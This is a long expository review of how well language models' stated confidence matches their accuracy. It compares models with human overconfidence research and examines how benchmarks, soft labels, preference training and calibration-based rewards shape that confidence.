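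On SciQ, where the models were right 96% of the time, they could have been overconfident by at most 4 points but underconfident by far more. A judge who occasionally hedges will look underconfident on such a test. The format probably added to the apparent underconfidence, since the models had to divide 100% among four options, and any probability they gave to a wrong option lowered their confidence in the right one.

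HaluEval measures a model's confidence in answers it was given rather than answers it chose itself, so it doesn't measure overconfidence in the usual sense. The researchers showed a model a question and an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. About half of the answers were deliberate fabrications. The "accuracy" of 52% is the share of true answers in the set, so no model could raise it. A high score shows that a model accepted false answers, perhaps because it had been told they were its own.

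The logic puzzles are more informative, because they were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models got at least 95% of them right, and their mean confidence was 94%. The other seven averaged 37% right, with a mean confidence of 78%. Accuracy therefore differed by 59 points and confidence by only 16, on the same questions. However, the comparison covers only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only those that every model had answered in a readable form.

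*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in 12 models. On standard tasks, stated confidence exceeded accuracy in all of them except a Claude model. The researchers also derived estimates of success from the models' judgments of how much effort a task needed. In all 12 models, estimated success minus accuracy was greater on hard tasks than on standard ones. For the GPT model, this difference grew from 1.5 points to 25.7.

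### A test with known probabilities

The six question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. They tell a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a 25-year-old man, for example, it might guess 78 and give a 35% chance of being within five years.

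The researchers score the answer with US life tables, which list the chance q(i) that a person who reaches age i will die at that age. Someone who is now a years old can die at age i only after surviving every year in between, so

chance of dying at age i = [1 − q(a)] × [1 − q(a + 1)] × … × [1 − q(i − 1)] × q(i).

The true probability that the guess is close enough is the sum of the chances of dying at each age in the range. Suppose 60% of 25-year-old men reach 78 and 5% of those die at that age. The chance of dying at 78 is then 3%. A guess of 78, give or take a year, covers three ages with roughly that chance each, so it has about a 9% chance of being right.

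When the margin widened from 1 year to 20, the true probability rose by 82 points, but the models' mean confidence rose by only 46.

Several of the artefacts that produce a hard-easy effect in any judge can't be responsible here. Luck made even Merkle's perfect judge show the effect, but it plays no part here because LifeEval uses the expected score itself. A judge who reported the true probability would have an overconfidence score of exactly 0 at every margin. The life tables determine which questions are hard, so a model's own results can't make a question look hard or easy. Nobody picked the questions for their surprising answers. Slips at the ends of the scale matter a little. If they were as large as Juslin and colleagues estimated for people, a judge who meant to report 9.6%, the true probability at the narrowest margin, would report about 12% on average, still far below the 34.2%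 that the models reported.

The difficulty is apparent from the model's task, since being right to within one year is clearly harder than being right to within 20, whereas it is hidden from someone comparing two unfamiliar cities.

For each model, Michael and colleagues calculate the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is 100% minus the best possible guess's chance of being right. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all. The average slope was 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence stayed at about 80% regardless of difficulty. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. On the same scale, the untrained people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study would have a slope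 of 0.63 and the experts 0.40, although they answered different questions from the models.

The models were about equally good at guessing. Ten of the 11 made guesses with an average chance of success between 53% and 55%, not far below the 57% average for the best possible guesses. So the differences in slope come almost entirely from differences in confidence.

Some models may have low slopes because they had memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those by GPT-o3, but in almost none of those by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Those two are also reasoning models, and their slopes were only 0.18 and 0.26 on responses with no sign of memorised tables. GPT-4o, a chat model that showed no strong evidence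 either, had a slope of 0.60 on such responses. Memorisation may therefore help lower the slope, but a model can have a low slope without it.

Reasoning is another possible explanation. DeepSeek-R1, which was built by training the base version of DeepSeek-V3 to reason, had a slope of 0.053, compared with 0.782 for DeepSeek-V3. But the extra training may have changed the model in other ways too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running GPT-5 at three levels of effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Some additional reasoning seems to have helped, but the difference between standard and high is well within the variation from run to run.

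The chat models may also have misread the question. The prompt describes confidence first as the probability that "your answer is correct" and only later as the probability that the true age falls in the range. A model that took this as a question about the general quality of its guess would have no reason to change its confidence when the margin changed. This resembles the suggestion that people who give 90% ranges don't mean 90% literally.

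Even a slope of 0 would not show that a model can gauge the limits of its own knowledge. The uncertainty in LifeEval is about when strangers will die, and a model can calculate it from public mortality tables, but no such table gives the chance that the model has misunderstood a physics problem.

### Comparisons with people

Xu and colleagues also compared their three models with human quiz results that Moore and Healy had published. They concluded that the models, like people, were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but that the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. They couldn't obtain the original questions, so the people and the models took different tests.

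Moore and Healy's participants estimated their scores on ten-question quizzes. The most similar method that Xu and colleagues tried was to have a model answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. With this method, Llama 3 70B seems to have given nearly the same estimate every time. It got 56.7% right on high-school physics, with an expected calibration error of 23.3 points, and 65.0% right on high-school chemistry, with an error of 15.0 points. Accuracy and calibration error add up to 80% in both subjects, and also in college physics and college chemistry, as they would if Llama always answered "eight out of ten".

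The same arithmetic suggests that GPT-4o did adjust its confidence to the difficulty of the questions. Its estimate appears to have fallen from about 87% on high-school physics, where it got 74% right, to about 70% on expert-level chemistry, where it got 39% right. Its confidence fell about half as far as its accuracy. Untrained people's confidence moved even less in the 1980 study, so it isn't clear that GPT-4o was less sensitive to difficulty than people, though that conclusion is safer for Llama.

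Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models became more confident as experts and less confident as laymen, but their accuracy hardly changed. The statistical artefacts can't explain this change in confidence, because they all depend on differences in accuracy. The models seem to have adopted the confidence they associate with a layman while keeping their own knowledge, since a true simulation of a layman should also have made a layman's mistakes.

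The experiment that Xu and colleagues present as a test of overplacement doesn't really measure how models rank themselves against others, because a model playing an expert isn't estimating how well experts would do.

Other instructions had the model play a person of a given race, gender or age. Llama and Claude 3 Sonnet were underconfident in every role, and more so when playing women than men. GPT-4o hardly varied across roles. The findings on race are less reliable because the paper reports in one place that Asian personas raised confidence and in another that they lowered it.

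Cash and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same questions, which makes the comparison fairer. Besides the football predictions, they used the drawing game, 22 trivia questions and 30 questions about life at an unnamed university. Both people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after each task. The table gives the overconfidence score for each estimate.

| Judge | Drawings: before, after | Trivia: before, after | University: before, after |
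|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.04, 0.02 | −0.02, −0.08 | 0.08, 0.04 |
| ChatGPT | 0.04, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.21, 0.22 |
| Gemini | 0.46, 0.67 | 0.22, 0.30 | 0.04, 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | −0.09, −0.05 | −0.01, 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 0.07, 0.02 | 0.13, 0.11 |

The chatbots differed more from each other than from people. After the task, ChatGPT and Gemini were more overconfident than people in all three cases, while Claude Sonnet was close to calibrated in both its tasks. Gemini's estimates got worse with experience every time, most in the drawing game.

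People's estimates improved after the drawings and, less clearly, after the university questions, but not after the trivia. On the trivia, they expected to get about half of the questions right and did, but afterward guessed that they had done worse than chance. The claim that people learn from a task and models don't is therefore too simple.

On two of these tasks, people did barely better than chance. They got 11.5 of the 22 trivia questions and 15.5 of the 30 university questions right, where guessing would give 11 and 15. The researchers wrote the trivia questions to be hard to look up, and some involved close comparisons. For example, people had to judge whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season, when the true number was 69. Overconfidence on such questions is little evidence of how sure the same judges would be on ordinary ones. Near-chance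 accuracy also gives judges little basis for being more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. On the trivia, people's AUC was 0.50, meaning their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than random, while the best model, Claude Sonnet, reached 0.65.

Cash and colleagues also checked whether people and models were overconfident about the same items. In the drawing game, the overconfidence of people and of ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.91 across the 20 words. Their accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.87, which makes this weaker evidence that they misjudge the same things than it would otherwise be. If people and ChatGPT had each kept their confidence constant across the words, their overconfidence would still have had a correlation of 0.87, because only accuracy would have varied. On the trivia questions, the correlation between people's overconfidence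 and that of each of the four models was between 0.01 and 0.11. Most of the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

People and models often find different questions hard. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of eight models failed each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems and compared this with difficulty ratings derived from human results. The correlation was 0.35 in one collection of problems and 0.54 in the other. A model that copied human confidence problem by problem would therefore often misjudge which problems it could solve.

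Bao and colleagues also found that disagreement between a model's answers can indicate a problem's difficulty better than its token probabilities do. They reworded each problem in seven ways and counted how often a model's answers disagreed. This disagreement had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.56 with how many other models failed the problem, compared with 0.24 to 0.26 for the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities. So a model may have information about difficulty even when its confidence doesn't reflect it.

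Asking models directly how hard a problem is may not extract that information. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each problem. They recognised the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest had little to do with how often they solved them. Adding a red herring hurt their performance most on problems they had rated easy.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect in models

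The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that the least competent people overestimate themselves the most. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) report the same pattern in four models, each tested on 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 99.5% | 0.19 |
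| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 86% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2 | 23% | 96% | 0.72 |

Merkle's condition for tests also applies to judges. In this table, confidence varies by only 14 points and accuracy by 58, so the least accurate model was almost certain to be the most overconfident. If all four models had reported 95% every time, the table would have looked much the same. Such uniform confidence would be a dangerous fault, but it wouldn't show that incompetence causes overconfidence.

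The pattern also depends on including Kimi K2, and Kimi K2's results are hard to believe. Among the other three models, the most accurate is more overconfident than the second most accurate. Kimi K2 got 6.6% right on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the best of four endings for a short text. Guessing would give 25%, so ignorance can't explain the score. The scoring program probably misread Kimi K2's answers.

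The confidence figures also seem to contain an error. A set of numbers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 86 can't have a standard deviation above √(86 × 14), or about 35, but the one reported for Claude Haiku 4.5 is 41.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) describes tests of six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog, where they did badly, than about Python and JavaScript. Models that were equally confident about every language would also produce this result, and the researchers don't rule out a purely statistical effect.

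The paper's correlations are inconclusive. According to its text, the models overestimated themselves more where they performed better, which contradicts the main claim. The paper also gives identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and for the six models. A correlation across six models couldn't reach the reported p-value of about 2 in 100 million, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

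Comparing models with the same accuracy is a better way to look for differences in self-knowledge. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 69% of the time, but their ECEs were 0.10 and 0.20. Since their accuracy was about the same, the difference must come from how they assign confidence, which shows that a model's competence doesn't determine its calibration.

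### Benchmarks as selected samples

Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that quiz writers make people look overconfident by choosing questions likely to mislead them. Benchmark makers often do the same to models, and more systematically. A benchmark that every model can solve is of little use, so they look for questions that models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam excluded proposed questions that leading models of the time could answer. Ghosh and Panday describe HellaSwag as "adversarially filtered" to be hard for language models.

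Psychologists choose hard questions for models too. In Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*, Daniel Oppenheimer, one of Cash's co-authors, says that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and answered correctly, with suitable confidence. He and his colleagues avoided such questions to expose the models' weaknesses.

Filtering lowers a model's accuracy most when the benchmark's makers used that same model as the filter. Other models make only some of the same mistakes, and later models may no longer make them. Years after HellaSwag was filtered, Claude Haiku 4.5 was underconfident on it, with a mean confidence of 74% and an accuracy of 83%. Filtering against older models therefore can't explain all of the overconfidence that newer models show on Humanity's Last Exam.

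Wrong answer keys may account for some of the gap. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that confidently gives the right answer will look overconfident if the key is wrong. Even so, a 30% error rate in two subjects couldn't produce most of a 50-point gap across the whole exam.

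A fair test of the ecological argument would draw questions at random from those that people ask. Two of the question sets in these studies come fairly close, because their questions began as Google searches. Xu and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from one of these sets, Natural Questions, and another 100 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI collected by looking for ones that GPT-4 got wrong. They gave both samples to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

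| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 31% |
| Confidence, stated with the answer | 77% | 87% |
| Confidence, estimated without answering | 75% | 25% |

GPT-4o was nearly calibrated on questions from real searches. The 3-point gap between its confidence and accuracy could easily be due to chance, given that there were 100 questions. It was overconfident by 56 points on the filtered questions. This difference resembles the one between city pairs and general-knowledge questions, but is much larger. In the review by Juslin and colleagues, people's mean confidence was the same on selected and representative questions, whereas GPT-4o was 10 points more confident on the selected ones.

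The filtered questions were also much harder, so the comparison can't separate selection from difficulty. Juslin and colleagues separated the two for people by matching samples with equal accuracy, and the same method would work for models.

The last row of the table weakens the ecological explanation. When GPT-4o only estimated how many questions it could answer, its estimate fell from 75% to 25%, below its accuracy of 36% in that version of the test. People who fall for a trick question usually have no warning that it is one, whereas GPT-4o apparently could detect that the SimpleQA questions were hard, but its confidence no longer reflected this once it had produced an answer.

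BoolQ is the second set that began as Google searches. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on it by 10 points on average, and only GPT-o3 was underconfident. People showed almost no overconfidence on representative questions, so if BoolQ counts as representative, selection can't fully explain the models' overconfidence. Some of the 10 points may come from the scoring, because each BoolQ question originally came with a Wikipedia passage that settled the answer. Michael and colleagues left the passages out, so a model could give a defensible answer that didn't match the key.

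Searches are still a poor substitute for what people ask chatbots. Both sets include only questions that a Wikipedia page could answer, while chatbot users also ask for advice, computer code and opinions about their own documents. A company that runs a chatbot could easily draw a random sample of these requests, but deciding which answers were right would be much harder, and many requests have no single right answer. The mix of requests also changes over time, because people probably bring harder questions to better models. The same model could therefore be well calibrated on last year's requests and overconfident on this year's.

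## What a model learns when trained on or scored against human confidence

Language models' overconfidence resembles people's, but that alone doesn't show that they learned it from people. Human miscalibration could reach a model in four ways. Models imitate human text, including what people write about how sure they are. Developers may train a model on labels that contain human probabilities, or on people's preferences between answers. They may also choose between models using a benchmark that compares them with people. Training on stated probabilities teaches a model to copy people's numbers directly, while preference training can make a model overconfident without giving it any human confidence to copy.

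### Why training on a stated probability copies its errors

Suppose an annotator is 75% sure that a blood cell is a blast. A soft label preserves the annotator's doubt by giving 75% to "blast" and 25% to "not a blast", whereas a hard label would record only "blast".

Models usually learn from such labels by minimising cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score with the label's probabilities in place of the outcome. If the label gives an answer the probability q and the model gives it p, then

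cross-entropy = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The slope of this penalty as p changes is

(p − q) / [p(1 − p)].

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the penalty is lowest when p equals q. The actual outcome doesn't enter the formula, so training pushes the model towards 75% even if cells like this one are blasts only 60% of the time.

Copying people's confidence need not reproduce their miscalibration, though. If people say 75% on hard questions and get 60% right, but say 85% on easy questions and get 95% right, they show the usual hard-easy effect. A model that copies their confidence exactly, but gets 90% of the hard questions and 97% of the easy ones right, is underconfident by 15 points on the hard questions and 12 on the easy ones. This slightly reverses the hard-easy effect, because the model's confidence rises by 10 points from hard to easy and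 its accuracy by only 7.

This model would have to get its answers from one source and its confidence from another. A language model could, for instance, learn facts from textbooks and ways of expressing confidence from conversations. A classifier trained only on people's soft labels gets both from those labels, so its calibration depends on whether people make the same mistakes.

Assume that many people label each question, that each question has two possible answers, and that people are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. If they all miss the same 40% of the hard questions, the average label on those questions gives 75% to the wrong answer. The model repeats the mistakes and is exactly as overconfident as the people. But if the mistakes are spread evenly, then on every hard question 60% of people give the right answer a probability of 75% and the other 40% give it 25%.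 The average label gives the right answer

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55.

A model that learns this average always picks the right answer but is only 55% confident in it.

| | Hard questions: confidence, accuracy | Overconfidence score | Easy questions: confidence, accuracy | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75%, 60% | 0.15 | 85%, 95% | −0.10 |
| Model that copies their confidence but answers better | 75%, 90% | −0.15 | 85%, 97% | −0.12 |
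| Model trained on average labels, shared mistakes | 75%, 60% | 0.15 | 85%, 95% | −0.10 |
| Model trained on average labels, mistakes spread evenly | 55%, 100% | −0.45 | 81.5%, 100% | −0.185 |

Real annotators fall between the cases in the last two rows. The blood-cell classifier described at the start learned from averaged probabilities and was underconfident, so its annotators seem to have made different mistakes from one another.

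### Confidence ratings and vote shares

Researchers often make soft labels by collecting one answer from each of several people and using the share who chose each answer, without asking anyone how sure they are. In *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, Liu (2023) gives an example in which four of six reviewers judge a chatbot's answer toxic, and concludes that the answer is "67% likely" to contain toxic information.

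A vote share measures disagreement among reviewers, so an individual's overconfidence can't affect it. If four out of six reviewers say "toxic", the share is 67%, even if all six are certain of their answers. If all six lean towards "toxic" with only 55% confidence, the share is 100%. The share is also a rough measure when there are few reviewers. With four out of six, the share among all possible reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

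Liu's reading makes sense if "toxic" means what a randomly chosen reviewer would call toxic. On questions of fact, a vote share can be badly wrong because it reflects people's shared misconceptions, even though it leaves out their overconfidence. Fewer than 5% of the answers in the 1977 study by Fischhoff and colleagues correctly identified where most of the world's cacao came from, so a vote-share label would give the wrong answer a probability of more than 95%.

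The same distinction applies when a language model learns from human text. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token, and each text provides one hard label, the token its writer used. Over many similar texts, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares of writers who used each token. For an answer such as "Africa", this share works like a vote share, but for a phrase such as "I'm 90% sure", it is the share of writers who claim to be 90% sure, whether or not they are right 90% of the time. Imitation could therefore teach a model to state confidence as badly as people do, even if its token probabilities for the answers were well calibrated.

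Two findings from earlier sections suggest that models learn some of their habits of expressing confidence from human text. Most chat models give round percentages, as people do, and models told to answer as laymen become less confident without becoming less accurate. Neither finding shows how much of the models' average overconfidence comes from the text. A direct test would train two models on texts that differed only in how sure the writers claimed to be.

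### Soft labels from simulated and real experts

In *Learning with Confidence*, De Vries and Thierens (2024) tested what happens when the people who provide soft labels are miscalibrated. They used 17 public datasets, such as records of Titanic passengers and chemical measurements of wines. For each dataset, they trained a model and treated its predictions as the truth. They then hid some of the inputs, which made the answers uncertain, and estimated the probability of each answer by filling in the hidden inputs 1,000 times.

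Next, the researchers distorted these probabilities in four ways that psychologists have observed in people, making them too high, too low, too extreme or too moderate. At full strength, a simulated annotator whose probabilities were too extreme would typically turn 75% into 90%, and one whose probabilities were too moderate would turn it into 60%. The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on the distorted soft labels, and others on hard labels that kept only the most probable answer.

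The best results came from ensembles, which average the predictions of many classifiers. Ensembles trained on soft labels had a higher AUC than those trained on hard labels under all four kinds of miscalibration. AUC measures how well a model's probabilities separate cases that belong to a category from those that don't.

This is a lenient test of miscalibrated labels. AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, which the formulas for the four distortions preserve even at full strength. An annotator who turns 70% into 84% and 75% into 90% still ranks the two cases correctly. De Vries and Thierens also measured how far the models' probabilities were from the true ones. Soft labels did better on this measure too when the hidden inputs left a lot of uncertainty, but the two kinds of label did about equally well when those inputs left less. So miscalibrated confidence can still contain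 useful information, but the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on it will be well calibrated.

A simpler simulation in the same paper drew between 4 and 10,000 points from two overlapping clusters and used the labels to estimate the centre of one cluster. Accurate soft labels gave better estimates than hard labels at every sample size, and the advantage was largest in small samples. This is because one label of 75% contains about as much information as four hard labels at the same spot, three for one cluster and one for the other. With enough data, hard labels provide the same information.

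When the researchers added random errors of about 10 points to the soft labels but left the hard labels clean, hard labels worked better once there was enough data. This is probably because the researchers cut the faulty labels off at 0 and 100%. Near the ends of the scale, the errors could go only inwards, like the slips that Juslin and colleagues studied in people, and errors in the same direction don't cancel out as data accumulate.

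The last dataset in the paper contains the stated confidence of real experts. Medical professionals had reviewed hospital records, decided whether each patient had a urinary tract infection, and rated their confidence from 5 to 10. If the rating was 6 or lower, they discussed the case with a colleague until they agreed. The researchers converted the ratings to probabilities, so an 8 became 80%, and trained classifiers on up to 80% of the 717 usable cases. The best soft-label and hard-label methods predicted the experts' diagnoses equally well, but the soft-label methods came much closer to the experts' confidence.

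This is agreement with the experts, which De Vries and Thierens describe as better calibration. Nobody checked the experts' confidence against a confirmed diagnosis. If the experts were 90% confident and right 75% of the time, the model that came closest to them would also be the most overconfident.

### Why human labels can still improve calibration

Models trained on human soft labels are often better calibrated than models trained on hard labels, even though people are miscalibrated. This is partly because soft labels don't push a model towards certainty as hard labels do. A hard label gives one answer a probability of 1, so cross-entropy keeps falling until the model is 100% confident in that answer. A large neural network can memorise its training examples and become nearly certain of all of them. It is then almost as certain about new examples, on which it is less accurate.

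Koller, Kauermann and Zhu (2022), in *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification*, used satellite images of cities to measure how training on expert disagreement affects calibration. Ten experts had voted on the type of area in each image, such as "compact low-rise". A network trained on the majority vote had an expected calibration error of 9.8 points, compared with 5.8 for one trained on vote shares. A prediction counted as right if it matched the majority vote.

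They also tried two standard remedies that need no vote shares. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the right answer in every hard label and spreads it over all the answers. Temperature scaling makes a trained model's probabilities less extreme, by an amount that researchers choose using separate data. Together, these reduced the ECE of the network trained on majority votes to 3.2 points, lower than that of any version trained on vote shares. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from the labels being soft, regardless of how they were softened.

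Human labels may have another advantage, because they are softest where the images are ambiguous. With both remedies applied, the cross-entropy on new images was 0.95 for the network trained on vote shares and 1.02 for the other. Cross-entropy, like other proper scores, rewards discrimination as well as calibration, so this small difference suggests that the votes helped the network tell doubtful cases from clear ones.

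Averaging across annotators also cancels some of their individual mistakes and tends to produce moderate labels, as in the example where 75% became 55%. That moderation would be a fault in a perfectly trained model, but it can offset the overconfidence of a network that has memorised its training data.

### Human labels against machine-made labels

If soft labels help only because they are soft, a developer could save money by having another model produce them instead of people. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) compared human and model labels on images of digits. Some images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and others from a synthetic collection in which a program had blended two digits and a model had assigned the probabilities.

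The researchers recruited 480 annotators and collected about six judgments per image. For each digit from 0 to 9, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the image could show it, rather than giving a percentage. In one version of the labels, an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes". The labels therefore combine people's disagreement with a coarse measure of their doubt. Annotators agreed completely on 60% of the MNIST images but on 19% of the synthetic ones. On about a third of the synthetic images, the digit annotators favoured most differed from the original label.

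The table gives results for one of the three networks tested, on the synthetic images that the annotators disagreed about. The last column is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the human labels and is 0 for a perfect match.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy by the machine-made labels | Accuracy by the human majority | Divergence from the human labels |
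|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made | 88% | 56% | 1.61 |
| Human majority | 57% | 61% | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 59% | 65% | 0.48 |

Each source of labels does best when it is also used for scoring, so the first row can't show which labels are better. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative, because both networks learned from the same people. The soft labels added about 4 points of accuracy, even though the digit most people chose was the same in both cases.

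Pavlovic and colleagues use the divergence as their main measure of calibration. They argue that ECE is unsuitable for images on which people disagree, because it uses only the most probable answer. Their measure is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people will see, but it defines calibration as agreement with people instead of agreement between confidence and accuracy. Under that definition, a model could never be better calibrated than its annotators.

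MNIST allows a more independent check because its original labels record which digit the writer meant to write. On the images that divided the annotators, networks of the same type identified the intended digit 72.5% of the time after training on the original labels, 69.8% after training on the human majority labels and 73.7% after training on human soft labels. The difference between the original and soft labels is within run-to-run variation, so people's doubts about a digit were about as useful for training as knowing what the writer meant, and more useful than the majority labels.

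Even a network trained on human soft labels may not be uncertain about the same images as people. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) compared the spread of people's answers with the spread of a network's probabilities on three collections of photographs that several people had labelled. With ordinary training, the correlations were 0.22, 0.003 and 0.34. Adding human soft labels for some of the images raised them to 0.34, 0.09 and 0.47.

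The highest of these correlations accounts for only 22% of the variation in human uncertainty. Two of the three collections had only four to six judgments per image, which makes the human measure noisy and lowers any correlation with it. But the cross-entropy formula describes a model that fits its labels perfectly, while a real network has to predict which new images people would disagree about. According to the paper's abstract, human labels also improve calibration, but the reported results are correlations with human uncertainty, which can rise without any change in the gap between confidence and accuracy.

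### Preference training rewards confident answers

Chatbots go through a further stage of training that uses people's judgments but not their probability estimates. People compare pairs of responses and choose the one they think is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher rewards to responses that state high confidence, regardless of quality. They took pairs of responses, one known to be better, and added a line with a random confidence score. When they added a high score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low score (0 to 3) to another, the reward models consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when the response was the worse of its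 pair. When the better response had the low score and the worse one the high score, the reward models ranked the worse response higher much more often than they had without scores.

The experiment doesn't show that people share this preference. Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models rarely include explicit confidence scores, so the models had to extrapolate. They may have learned a human preference for confident answers, or they may have treated "Confidence: 9" as a sign of quality.

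The evidence that preference training harms calibration is also weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers tested two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning. They report that ordinary preference training raised ECE, but for Llama it lowered ECE in 9 of the 12 comparisons. For Mistral without written reasoning, it raised ECE on five of the six sets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

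Llama's ECE fell because it solved more problems, not because it became less confident. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this arithmetic, Llama's mean confidence was about 98% before the training and nearly 100% afterwards.

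A variant of the training provides better evidence against the reward models. The researchers asked Llama to state its confidence in a quarter of the simpler training prompts, so that the number could affect the reward model's score. This led to a higher ECE than ordinary preference training in 9 of 12 comparisons. On common-sense questions without written reasoning, Llama's accuracy was then 77% and its ECE was 0.22, so it must have claimed near-certainty almost every time. Its AUC was 0.51, hardly better than chance.

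Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other removes the confidence score before the reward model sees the response, and then adjusts the reward r according to the stated confidence s:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (s − 0.5).

High confidence raises the reward of a response that scores above average and lowers the reward of one that scores below. On the common-sense questions without written reasoning, ordinary preference training left Llama with an ECE of 0.17. The retrained reward model reduced this to 0.12, and the adjusted reward reduced it to 0.05. Neither method noticeably improved the AUC, so Llama mainly became less confident overall.

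The adjusted reward changes linearly with s, so a chatbot that expects its response to score even slightly above average would do best to claim 100%. A strictly proper scoring rule avoids this flaw.

### Rewarding calibration directly

Models can become overconfident in training without any human judgment. Developers often train reasoning models on questions with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and nothing discourages the model from sounding certain.

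*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, in this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the necessary paragraphs had been removed, so many questions were hard to answer. The model's accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but its ECE was 0.37 and its AUC 0.50. An ECE of 0.37 matches the gap between 63% accuracy and 100% confidence, so the model was apparently certain of every answer. It was already very confident before the training, perhaps because of the text it had learned from, but the final rise to complete certainty involved no human confidence.

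The researchers then subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. If the model states a confidence of q, it receives

1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer, and 0 − q² for a wrong one.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), as in the first section, so the expected reward is

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)².

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's reported confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model can't gain by giving a bad answer just because its confidence is easier to get right.

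Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is strictly proper, but combining it with a reward for correctness could teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Giving that answer and reporting 50% confidence would earn an expected 0.5 for correctness and lose 0.69 in the logarithmic penalty, for a total of −0.19. Giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0% would score exactly 0, so training would favor it. With the Brier penalty, the first option would score 0.25 and the second would still score 0.

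With the new reward, the model's ECE on the same kind of questions fell from 0.37 to 0.03 and AUC rose to 0.69, while accuracy stayed almost the same, at 62%. On six other question sets, ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.40 before any of this training. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions, but much of the miscalibration remained.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score to the numbers that a model might state. The model answers a question and is about to give a percentage. It has a probability w(i) of saying i%, for each whole number from 0 to 100. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

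Σ w(i) × (y − i/100)².

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it chose its percentage at random with those probabilities. The expected penalty is lowest when the model always gives the percentage closest to its real chance of being right, which is 67% if that chance is two in three.

The researchers trained three small models with this penalty on one set of questions and tested them on that set and four others. Average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral 8B, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5 7B. It is unclear why Qwen improved so much less. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, even Llama had an ECE of 0.20.

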